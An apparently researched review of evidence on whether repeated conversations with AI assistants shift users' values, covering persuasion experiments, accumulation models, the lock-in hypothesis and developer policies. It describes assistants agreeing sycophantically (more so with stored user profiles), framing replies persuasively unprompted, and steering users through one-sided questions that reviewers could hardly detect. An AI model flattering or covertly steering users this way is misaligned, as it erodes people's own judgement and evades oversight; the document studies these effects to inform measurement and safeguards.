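Each rating covers a single conversation. A user who asks eight times in one evening whether they were selfish about a wedding gets a moderate rating. If the same user asks once a week for eight weeks, each conversation may get a mild rating or none, although the total influence could be as large or larger. The researchers did not link conversations by the same person, so they could not tell whether the 7,883 conversations came from thousands of people or from a much smaller number who returned repeatedly. Finding out would require following the same users over time.

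The ratings also leave out some of the influences that the experiments tested. Opus 4.5 was instructed not to count conversations in which the assistant mainly validates value judgements that users already hold. Suppose the person with the job offer spends an hour explaining why their career should come first, and the assistant agrees. If repeatedly stating a view strengthens it, this person's priorities might shift, but the conversation could still be rated "none". It would count if the assistant gave its own verdict on the partner's character.

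An assistant that offers several perspectives and leaves the judgement to the user is also a model case of the rating "none", yet this is close to what the thinking partners in the advice experiment did when people's priorities shifted towards personal aims. That shift soon faded, but if such small shifts added up over many conversations, most of the drift could happen in conversations that the study classed as harmless. The rates therefore aren't an upper limit on how many people's values change, and because many users who ask for a verdict may ignore it or already agree with it, they aren't a lower limit either.

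### Whether each person must discover their own values

Sharma and colleagues use authenticity as the standard for judging changes in a user's values. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that replaces a user's value judgement with its own risks disempowering the user. They would apply this even to a well-meaning assistant with admirable values. The standard is practical because a company can ask whether users are making their own judgements without first deciding how much everyone should care about ambition or loyalty.

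However, people have always formed their values with other people's help. Children learn them from parents, and adults change them after talking to friends, reading novels or joining a church. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. Their rating instructions exempt "genuine moral learning", in which a user thinks an idea over and adopts it as their own. They also draw on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore people's ability to sense what mattered to them. His clients had a therapist's help in doing so.

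The disagreement is therefore about which kinds of help are acceptable. Asking someone what they value in a marriage seems different from telling them that their husband is a narcissist. But friends make such judgements too, and a blunt "you're being selfish" can lead to a change that the person is later grateful for. Objecting only when an assistant makes them requires a further reason, such as that the assistant has heard only one side and has never met the husband.

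The idea of discovery also suggests that a person's true values already exist. This fits poorly with the surveys in which people's priorities kept changing until about the age of 40. If a 25-year-old comes to care more about others after months of conversation, their earlier priorities may have been no truer than their new ones.

The rating instructions treat signs of ownership, such as "I've decided", as evidence of legitimate development, and "you convinced me" as a warning. These signs could easily mislead. A person who hears a good argument may honestly say that it convinced them, and people who have talked themselves into a position, as in the essay experiments, will probably feel that they decided for themselves.

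Another approach is to let users judge. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users consistently linked their continued use to having more control over their lives. Most of the researchers work for or with Google, which makes its own chatbot. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) objects that critics often treat users' accounts of their relationships with AI as symptoms of a problem instead of as testimony. This is a fair warning against calling a change inauthentic merely because an assistant was involved.

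Users' testimony also has limits. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can act effectively on values that are not their own, and the writers who used a slanted tool felt in control while it supplied their ideas. Asking people whether they endorse a change is even less reliable when the change is in their values, because they will judge it by their current priorities. Someone who now puts their career first may think they used to waste their time.

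## What the cases predict for months of use

No published study appears to have tracked people's value priorities through months of conversations with an assistant, so any prediction has to rely on shorter studies of narrower questions. The table compares the main ones. Their effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because some studies used a control group and others compared two groups that received opposite messages.

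| Study | Who spoke or wrote | Which way the listener or assistant leaned | What was measured | Size of the change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Students describing a man | Liked or disliked him | Memory of an essay about him | *d* = 1.23 when the description succeeded | About ten minutes; two weeks in the 1978 original |
| Vaidis and colleagues | Students writing against their own view | No reply | Attitude to tuition fees | *d* = 0.26 to 0.31 | No later test |
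| Arieli and colleagues | Students writing in praise of benevolence | Materials favoured benevolence | Importance of benevolence | *d* = 0.53 | *d* = 0.43 after four weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Adults discussing a stranger's dilemma | Told to stay neutral | Value priorities | *d* = 0.37 to 0.51 | Close to zero one task later |
| Lyu and colleagues | Adults discussing 20 dilemmas | Towards rules or consequences | Verdicts on the same dilemmas | *d* = 0.90 and 0.98 | *d* = 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
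| Teng and colleagues | Young adults discussing everyday wrongdoing | Against the person's first rating | Ratings of the same acts (1–9) | 1.25 points stricter, 0.50 more lenient | 1.48 and 0.67 after two weeks, partly regression to the mean |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Adults discussing policies | No instruction either way | Support for the policies (0–10) | 0.94 to 1.30 points, including random variation | No later test |
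| Cheng and colleagues | Adults discussing their own quarrel | Agreed or criticised | Feeling in the right (1–7) | 1.04 points between the groups | No later test |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Adults discussing personal topics for three weeks | Agreed or stayed neutral | Advice-seeking and social satisfaction | *d* = 0.19 and 0.20 | No test after the three weeks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users in everyday conversations | Not controlled | Potential for distorted value judgement | Moderate or severe in 1 in 190 conversations | Single conversations only |

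Only Arieli and Rahman and their colleagues measured how important people's values were to them. The benevolence exercise still had an effect after four weeks, while the effect of the neutral conversations was almost gone within minutes.

### Why some changes lasted and others faded

The results of Lyu and colleagues contrast just as sharply with those for the neutral assistants. Two weeks after the discussions, the differences between Lyu's two groups were still 59% and 74% of their initial size. Unlike the neutral assistants, Lyu's assistants argued for a principle, and the participants talked for much longer and judged the same dilemmas at every test. Any of these three features could explain why the change lasted.

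An assistant that reasons from one principle through twenty dilemmas gives the user a rule to apply later. A neutral assistant offers considerations on several sides, which may leave the user with nothing to apply once the topic changes. The benevolence exercise fits this explanation, since it also favoured one side and had a lasting effect.

But influence in a clear direction can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models persuaded people more effectively than human experts. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, only 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment with 2,888 people, an AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

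Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. The persuasion experiments give this only limited support. Most of the AI's effect faded, although the share that remained was at least as large as it was for human persuaders.

The amount of discussion also differed. Lyu's participants had about 49 exchanges each, while people with a neutral assistant typically sent five messages. A month-long trial offers some evidence that repeated conversations have a larger effect than a single one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models that behaved like a friend with models that kept their distance. After four weeks of conversations, people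 with the friendly models believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious than people with the distant models did, by 4.93 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.88 points and not statistically reliable.

This comparison is limited because people in the single-conversation group gave their final answers a month after their only conversation, so a real effect could have faded by then. Kirk and colleagues also did not assign people at random to one conversation or many. Teng's participants spent only five minutes on each act, yet some of their ratings, especially those pushed towards strictness, probably stayed changed for two weeks. A long discussion may help a change last, but it does not seem necessary.

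The most troublesome explanation is that Lyu's and Teng's experiments retested the same items, so participants could have repeated conclusions they remembered without any lasting change in values. The last round of the advice experiment used a new dilemma and new portraits, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat. If they had been asked about the job offer again two weeks later, they might also have shown a lasting shift.

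Memory can't explain everything. Lyu's rule-based assistant also affected answers about policies that nobody had discussed, although only in the same session. The benevolence exercise had a lasting effect on ratings of a general value, though its sample was small. The most plausible reading is that direction and retesting both contributed, and that conclusions about particular cases last longer than changes in what seems important. This would fit research cited by Rahman and colleagues in which conversations with AI lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. People can still remember a fact that disproves a theory a month later, but a conversation that only made their career feel important gives them no such fact to remember.

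### A simple model of accumulation

Even a change that mostly fades could build up if the next conversation comes before it is gone. The numbers that follow illustrate how much this buildup depends on the fading, but they are not a forecast.

Suppose each conversation pushes a user's priorities by *s* points, and a share *r* of any earlier change survives until the end of the next conversation. Then:

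Change after each talk = *r* × change after the previous talk + *s*

The advice experiment suggests that *s* is about 0.4 points on the scale for personal focus. If half of each change carries over to the next talk, the user has moved 0.4 points after the first talk, 0.6 after the second (half of 0.4, plus 0.4) and 0.7 after the third. As the total change grows, more points fade between talks, so the total levels off when the loss equals the push, at *s* ÷ (1 − *r*).

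| Share carried over (*r*) | After 1 talk | After 5 talks | After 30 talks | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.40 | 1.64 | 3.83 | 4.00 |

A change of 4.0 points is implausible. Participants in the advice experiment began with a personal focus of about −0.4, so they would end at about +3.6. On the six-point questionnaire, this could mean an average rating of 5.3 for the personal portraits and 1.7 for the social ones. Someone with those ratings would care about success and independence and hardly at all about family, safety or fairness. The change would also be almost five times the standard deviation of participants' first-round scores.

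The formula gives this result because it makes every push as strong as the first, however far the user has already moved. Real pushes would probably weaken, since someone who already puts their career first has less room to move in that direction. Suppose the push shrinks in proportion as the user approaches a limit of one point, so that a user who is still half a point from where they started receives a push of 0.2 instead of 0.4. The total then levels off at 0.57 if half carries over and at 0.87 if nine-tenths does. The limit of one point is arbitrary, but any limit prevents the runaway result.

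The direction of the pushes matters as much as their size. A user might discuss a promotion on Monday, which brings ambition to mind, and a sick parent on Tuesday, which brings family to mind. If each push is equally likely to go either way, the average user does not move. Individual users still do, and their typical distance from the start (the standard deviation) is *s* ÷ √(1 − *r*²). With nine-tenths carried over and no ceiling, this is 0.92 points, compared with 4.0 for steady pushes. An agreeing assistant could push each user steadily in one direction, and the pushes could still cancel out in the average across users.

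The share of a change that carries over also depends on how often people talk to the assistant. If half of a change fades each day, a daily user's change levels off at 0.8 points just after each conversation. A weekly user keeps less than 1% of the change from one conversation to the next, so theirs stays at about 0.4 points. To count as drift, a change must also last between conversations. Just before the next conversation, the daily user's change is 0.4 points and the weekly user's is almost zero.

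The advice experiment roughly indicates which values of *r* are plausible. The small differences that remained after the next task fit an *r* near zero. Given the margin of error, *r* could be as high as one-half, but probably not nine-tenths. That task came only minutes later. A real user might wait a day, but might also return to the same dilemma.

*s* may also change from one conversation to the next. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly models were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. If people pay less attention as the novelty wears off, later pushes may be weaker. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by an agreeing assistant over three weeks, which could make later pushes stronger. Neither team measured how strongly the assistants pushed people's values.

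### What month-long trials have measured

Some trials have run long enough to test whether effects accumulate, but they have mostly measured loneliness, attachment and opinions of AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one such trial, in which 981 people were asked to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Some participants typed, and others spoke to a chatbot with a neutral or an expressive voice. Some chose their own topics, and others followed either personal or impersonal daily prompts.

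The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The first version of their paper reported several differences between the groups, but the abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how four weeks of use compares with no use. In the first version, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much time to spend, so their circumstances may explain both the heavier use and the worse outcomes.

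One of the personal prompts asked ChatGPT to help the participant reflect on what they were most grateful for in life. A month of such conversations would give people a good opportunity to talk themselves into new priorities. If Fang and colleagues had given a values questionnaire at the start and end, they could have compared how those participants' values changed with how values changed among participants who discussed less personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

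Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates. The warmer models made people more attached to the AI and more interested in future AI companionship, but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People's beliefs about AI consciousness also changed. This is the nearest result to a general shift in outlook, because it concerned AI systems in general and not only the one people had used. But people can come to think that AI is conscious without changing how much they care about ambition, tradition or other people.

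Other projects followed repeated conversations but asked different questions:

- *Talk2AI* (2026) had people discuss one fixed topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI model over four weeks. It recorded after each session how far they had been persuaded. This is well suited to studying whether opinions on one subject keep moving.
- *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited 139 users of AI companions for a study lasting several weeks, and tracked how they saw the chatbot.
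- *AI and My Values* (2026) had people chat casually for weeks with a chatbot that then described their values. The researchers interviewed them about how accurate and convincing they found the description, not about whether their values had changed.

Nobody has tested for value drift over months of use. These trials did not, and neither did the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The fact that no trial has found value drift is therefore weak evidence against it.

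### When assistants learn from the people they influence

A change too small to matter to one person could matter if it spread through a population. Companies train assistants partly on what people write and which answers they prefer, so an assistant may learn views from users and repeat them to other users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could reduce the variety of people's beliefs and values until one set becomes dominant and hard to change.

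Their mathematical model is about a group of people who try to estimate an unknown number, with one AI adviser and no contact between them:

1. Each person repeatedly takes a measurement that contains random error, and averages their own measurements.
2. The AI learns each person's current estimate and how certain they are. It combines these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones, but discounts each person's certainty by a factor called λ₁.
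3. The AI tells everyone the combined estimate. Each person adds it to their own evidence, after discounting the AI's certainty by a factor λ₂.
4. The AI learns the new estimates, which now include its own earlier advice, and the process repeats.

The mistake happens in the third step, when each person treats the AI's advice as independent evidence. The advice already contains their own earlier estimate, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns their exaggerated certainty and passes it on.

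The mistake grows when the number of users multiplied by λ₁ and λ₂ exceeds 1. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1. If both are 0.12, the product is 1.44, so an early measurement counts 1.44 times as much after one trip from the users to the AI and back, and about 38 times as much after ten. New measurements cannot outweigh so many copies of the old ones, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong number. If both are 0.08, the product is 0.64, the copies lose their influence, and everyone approaches the truth.

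This condition may be harder to meet than it looks, even with a billion users. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust each source less as the group grows, and the same could apply to an AI. If it gave each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, which amounts to averaging their views, the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that AI models gain from sources other than human opinion, could move the system away from lock-in.

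The proof does not directly cover value priorities. In the model, there is a correct number and everyone receives new evidence about it, but nobody measures how much ambition should count against a partner's wishes. The double counting may still carry over to values if users take an agreeing reply as independent support for their own priorities.

### Simulated believers and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues explored how the loop might work in ordinary language by having a small OpenAI model play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. The same model played an authority that presented itself as an expert but had no information beyond the 100 characters' beliefs. In every round, the characters consulted the authority and revised their opinions. One of the four topics was whether population decline is good for future generations.

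The group's opinions became more alike and more extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposing views, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. The researchers told the characters how much to trust the authority and gave them no other source of evidence, so the simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in under these conditions, but not that people would defer to an assistant in the same way.

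Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, grouped related ones into a tree and focused on the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their diversity score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

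The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Qiu and colleagues consider this a sign of the loop, because the new versions had learned from newer human data, and most other influences on users would change gradually rather than on those dates.

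A new version could also change what people ask about for other reasons. It might refuse different requests, or attract different ones by being better at some tasks. The researchers analysed the most active 1% of users individually to check that the decline was not just due to a change in who used the site. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07). The researchers call the findings early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

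The range of concepts in people's messages is also a poor measure of their values. Someone who stops asking about religion may be just as religious, and two people who both ask about abortion may want opposite laws. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) adds that collections such as WildChat lack users' full histories, so they show only snapshots of how a person's behaviour develops. In the advice experiment, where researchers did measure values, people moved in the same direction without converging on the same ranking.

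Another simulation is less direct evidence about value drift than it may seem. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 characters from real respondents' answers to the World Values Survey and had AI models play them in some 4,000 conversations. Between 2% and 7% of the characters drifted from their values after repeated discussions, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values in the first place.

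These percentages measure how well a model keeps to a role, not how often people change. The characters had no childhood, family or job to keep their values stable. After each conversation, a model also wrote a summary that included its estimate of how the discussion had affected the character's values, and the next conversation began from that summary. The high failure rate at the start is a reason for caution about Qiu and colleagues' simulation too, because it also used an AI model to stand in for people with different convictions.

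### The case for expecting little drift

The evidence on fading is the strongest reason to expect little drift in most users. If the neutral conversations in the advice experiment are typical, daily use would cause small, temporary shifts that add up to little. Many conversations would cause no shift at all, because requests to correct code or explain a spreadsheet rarely involve a conflict between values.

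The assistant also competes with other influences, such as family, colleagues and television. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues spent only about five minutes a day with ChatGPT. Some of the assistant's influence will also replace what users would have received elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues similarly that AI's net effect on politics depends on how good its information is compared with the alternatives. It cites an experiment in which people learned as much about political issues from AI models as from Google Search. If someone would otherwise have read ten career websites, an assistant that dwells on careers may have very little additional effect.

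The stability of adults' values gives the same expectation only limited support, because the Dutch survey that found a fairly steady order of values ended in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Values that were stable under the influences of that time might not resist a new one. Respondents' values did change as they aged or had children, so gradual pressure in a consistent direction can evidently have an effect.

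These reasons apply least to someone who returns to the same unresolved conflict every evening, such as the person with the job offer, because more of the earlier change could carry over. If the assistant also emphasises the career side each time, the changes would not cancel out. The average change across all users could then be close to zero even if a small group's values changed considerably.

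## Assistant behaviour that could strengthen or weaken the change

Whether small changes add up over months depends on how strongly each conversation influences the user and whether those influences point in the same direction. An assistant's maker can affect both. Researchers have mostly studied how assistants agree with users, but an assistant also chooses which considerations to mention, rewords what users write, gives opinions and may remember earlier conversations. Most experiments on these behaviours measured opinions about facts or policies, so applying their results to values is largely inference.

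### Which considerations the assistant raises

As the experiment on defence spending showed, an assistant can change people's preferences by emphasising some considerations over others, even when the facts stay the same.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often assistants use persuasive techniques without being told to persuade. They simulated conversations between five models and invented users, who asked about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Another model labelled the techniques in the 7,657 replies and found at least one in all but 3.

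That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of 40 techniques includes appealing to logic, which almost any explanation does. The result for framing is more informative. Framing means presenting information so that its good or bad side stands out, and it appeared in 34% of the models' replies but only about 5% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Because the users were simulated, the audit can't show whether this framing changes anyone's views. If it does, users will probably move towards whichever value the emphasised points support.

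### Restating the user's view

Assistants often begin by summarising what the user has said. Suppose the person with the job offer writes that their partner "isn't keen" on moving. The assistant might reply that the partner "has some doubts" or is "holding you back". If the user repeats the stronger phrase in the next message, their impression of the partner could shift to match it, as in the audience-tuning experiments. Users may well leave an inexact summary uncorrected, since people left most paragraphs unedited when an AI model wrote up their political opinions.

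A stronger restatement can also have the opposite effect. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method developed by William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, deliberately uses this. If a client says that drinking isn't much of a problem, the counsellor may reply, without sarcasm, that it has never caused any trouble at all. Clients often object and start listing the trouble it has caused. An understated summary instead tends to keep people talking in the same direction.

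The effect of a restatement therefore probably depends on whether the user notices the exaggeration. People may correct a summary that makes them look unreasonable but accept one that makes them look wronged. An experimenter could test this by randomly giving users an accurate, exaggerated or understated summary of the same message.

### Early opinions and a confident tone

If an assistant states its opinion at the start, the user knows its view, as the students describing Michael knew their listener's, and can tune every later message to it. An assistant that waits can't influence the user's first description in this way. But if the user argues for one side in the meantime, that could strengthen the user's own leaning. The assistant might avoid both problems by asking for the facts before either party gives a verdict, though this is a conjecture.

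Models differ in how readily they give opinions and in which opinions they give. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine of them on controversial issues. Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a position, especially on political issues, while the others rarely declined. Seven models overwhelmingly favoured taking the US penny out of circulation, but Llama 3.1 8B favoured keeping it every time.

An assistant's tone also affects how far it shifts users' views. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people rated statements on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI message about each one and rated it again. Ratings moved towards the AI's position by an average of 15.6 points after plain messages, 13.2 after emphatic ones (with words such as "undoubtedly") and 10.6 after hedged ones. Emphatic messages were no better than hedged ones at making people switch sides. Messages with more facts, statistics and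 sources were more persuasive than those with few.

The plain tone was the model's default, and the researchers had the model rewrite its messages to produce the other versions. The rewrites may have sounded less natural, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result gives no reason to think an assistant must sound pushy to influence people. People also changed their views less when they started with a strong one, which fits the survey evidence that the values people care about most are generally more stable.

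If an assistant says that a career should come first in the same matter-of-fact tone it uses to say that rents are higher in another city, users may give the value judgement some of the authority they give the fact.

### Remembering the user

Many assistants store a profile of the user or draw on past conversations, which could make their influence more consistent. An assistant that has recorded a user as "career-focused" may base every later answer on that description, even after the user's priorities have changed.

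In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without a student's history, and checked whether the replies found any fault with the person asking. With a stored profile, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

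A model's knowledge of the user explains only part of this. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable after invented conversations that contained nothing about the student, so a long conversation may be enough for some models. When explaining political topics, however, the two models tested reflected a student's views more strongly only when they had inferred those views correctly. Jain and colleagues measured the models' answers, not whether the students changed.

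Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured change on both sides of the conversation. They recruited 266 US adults and assigned each to one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that began by opposing their view. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had personal details about the participant, including age, occupation, self-description and general opinions. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

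| Group | Change in participants' opinions | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Participants who debated a chatbot did not change significantly more than the control group. Jiang and colleagues write that personalisation amplified the shifts in both participants and chatbots, but participants' shifts differed by only 0.06 points between the two chatbots, far too little to distinguish from chance in groups of about 80. The chatbots, however, clearly moved towards the participants' views. Participants noticed this but underestimated how far the chatbots had moved, which could make it easier to mistake the concession for independent support.

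Memory could also counter drift. An assistant with a long record could notice a change in someone's priorities, as the sister did in the earlier example, and ask whether it was deliberate. Neither study tested this.

### Challenging the user

An assistant that challenges a user can raise considerations the user has left out. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) fully describes the two experiments with 1,035 people mentioned earlier. Participants rated their positions on four political issues and wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their position was most extreme. A chatbot then argued against what they had written, and they had to send it at least six messages.

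One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged participants' points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. Compared with a control group that chatted about firefighters, participants' opinions became less extreme after talking to either the blunt version (*d* = 0.28) or the attentive one (*d* = 0.27). These figures pool the two experiments, and the first alone found no reliable difference.

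Participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them after talking to the attentive version than after the blunt one (*d* = 0.55) or the chat about firefighters (0.23), which implies that the blunt version made them colder. People who had talked to the attentive version were also more willing to discuss the issue with a human opponent (0.29 compared with the blunt version) and much more willing to talk to the chatbot again (1.35).

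That last result matters commercially because challenging users can reduce their goodwill towards an assistant. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. The chatbot opposed them, supported them or gave both sides. The opposing chatbot changed opinions most, but people trusted it less. A more courteous challenge might avoid some of that loss of trust.

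Hruschka and Appel measured opinions only straight after the chat. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which the moderating effect of AI lasted a month. But in a second experiment, human persuaders and a static text reduced polarisation about as much as the AI did. This suggests that people responded mainly to the arguments and that conversation added little.

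This kind of challenge moves people towards the middle, which isn't always better. Hruschka and Appel themselves see no merit in moderating people's views when the other side is racist or opposed to democracy. Similarly, someone who has finally decided to leave a violent partner doesn't need an assistant to argue for staying.

### Listening that opens a question or closes it

A listener can affect a speaker's attitudes without offering arguments. Guy Itzchakov and colleagues study attentive, non-judgemental listening, in which the listener asks questions, paraphrases and tries to understand the speaker fully. Hruschka and Appel summarise experiments in which speakers with such listeners reflected more open-mindedly, became more aware of the limits of their knowledge and held less extreme attitudes. One explanation is that people who don't feel judged can stop defending their position and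 admit to mixed feelings.

This qualifies the older finding that repeating an attitude makes it more extreme. Someone who complains about their partner every evening may become more critical of them if the assistant affirms each complaint, but less critical if it helps them notice that they also admire the partner's caution.

Motivational interviewing uses similar skills to guide a client towards a particular goal. A counsellor might ask a heavy drinker what worries them about their drinking, then dwell on the answers that favour cutting down. The clients persuade themselves, because they supply the reasons, but the counsellor guides them. Where the right choice is unclear, as when someone is considering donating a kidney, Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors who want to stay neutral to explore both sides evenly.

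An assistant could use the same questions in either way. "What would you regret about staying?" and "What would you miss if you left?" are both sympathetic, open questions. But an assistant that asks only the first kind will collect reasons for taking the job, all in the user's own words. Anyone who checked its replies would find no false claims or advice, and could detect the steering only by looking at which questions it asked and which answers it followed up.

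The user's consent matters as well. A client who came for help with drinking knows what the counsellor is trying to achieve and probably wants it too, but the person with the job offer hasn't agreed to any such goal.

When current models try to persuade, they don't seem to rely on inviting users to reflect. Poungpeth and colleagues found such invitations in about 21% of ordinary replies, but in only 4% when they told the models to be persuasive. The models apparently supplied more arguments instead. Questions may still work. Jiang and colleagues found that 83% of the chatbot's questions about outside sources came just before a shift in the participant's stance. But they calculated this only for the 73 people who changed their opinion, so the figure greatly overstates how often such questions work.

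### Four policies for an assistant's maker

A developer could tell its assistant to stay neutral, to state its views openly, to offer opposing considerations or to help users clarify their values. No experiment has compared how all four affect users' values. The table lists the closest test of each.

| Policy | Closest test with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | Assistants told not to steer discussed a dilemma | Value priorities shifted, then returned almost to normal by the next task |
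| State a view openly | Researchers told writers that their AI tool was biased | The writers' opinions shifted just as much |
| Offer opposing considerations | Hruschka and Appel's chatbots argued against people's views | Opinions became less extreme straight afterwards |
| Help users clarify their values | People listed reasons for or against their values, without AI | They rated those values as more important |

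People with different values can accept **neutrality**, but it is hard to define. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a testable definition, in which a neutral answer wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups, and about equally from each. They collected ratings from 7,434 people and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. But approval doesn't measure influence, since both sides could like an answer that changes their views. A personal dilemma, such as whether to move when a partner doesn't want to, also has no opposing groups to poll, and the partner is not in the conversation.

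When an assistant is open about its views, users can argue with them instead of having to detect them. Openness also respects people who sincerely ask what the assistant would do. But in experiments, knowing about a slant has given people little protection from it, and a stated opinion gives users a position to adjust their own views towards. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes instructions for a compromise, in which a model need not deny having political opinions but may decline to share them, as a person might in a professional setting.

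Presenting **opposing considerations** has the best evidence, at least for opinions on policies. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries in which 77% wished that AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrections. People may not choose what they say they want, since just over half of the participants in one of the experiments on agreement preferred the agreeing assistant. The assistant must also decide what counts as the other side, which itself emphasises some views over others.

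**Clarifying values** fits best with the idea that users should make their own value judgements. But it isn't neutral, because asking someone why loyalty matters may make it matter more to them. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking about each competing value in turn and varying the order. Clarifying values seems the most defensible policy for a conflict like the job offer, but it also has the least direct evidence.

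### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* says the first version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later version that replaced this with the broader aim of seeking the truth together with the user. The assistant should be objective by default, avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, and leave decisions to them. The October 2025 *Model Spec* also says OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment that OpenAI will not use its own background instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity.

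The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

Under both companies' rules, therefore, an assistant should stay neutral, present opposing considerations and leave the final judgement to the user. These rules are better suited to preventing deliberate steering than accidental influence, such as the shift in the advice experiment. To find out whether its assistant influences users accidentally, a company would have to measure their values as well as check that replies follow the rules.

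Researchers have proposed more specific safeguards against mirroring. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports three suggestions from the team behind the two-week study: models could select relevant details from memory more carefully, replies that agree too much could be flagged, and users could adjust personalisation during long conversations. Jiang and colleagues suggest monitoring conversations for drift towards the user's position. Neither team tested its proposals. Flags may do little, like the warnings about biased writing tools, so a setting that changes the replies themselves seems more promising.

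## How value drift in users could be measured

To find out whether its assistant changes users' values, a company would have to ask the same people about their values repeatedly over months. The hard part is ruling out other reasons their answers might change.

A shift measured right after a conversation may soon fade, as it did in the advice experiment. Researchers studying value drift should therefore send questionnaires on randomly chosen days, record when each person last used the assistant, and test everyone again long after the trial has ended.

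Leijen and colleagues note that values also change with age and after personal or society-wide events. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, surveyed 187 people in July 2020, when infections were low, and approached them again about 100 days later, near the peak of the second wave. Average values had not changed, but people whose income had fallen during the pandemic were more likely to give more weight to conservation. Researchers who only compared heavy users of an assistant with light users could mistake the effects of such events for effects of the assistant, because someone who loses their job may both chat more and worry more about security. Random assignment solves this, since job losses will be about equally common in every group.

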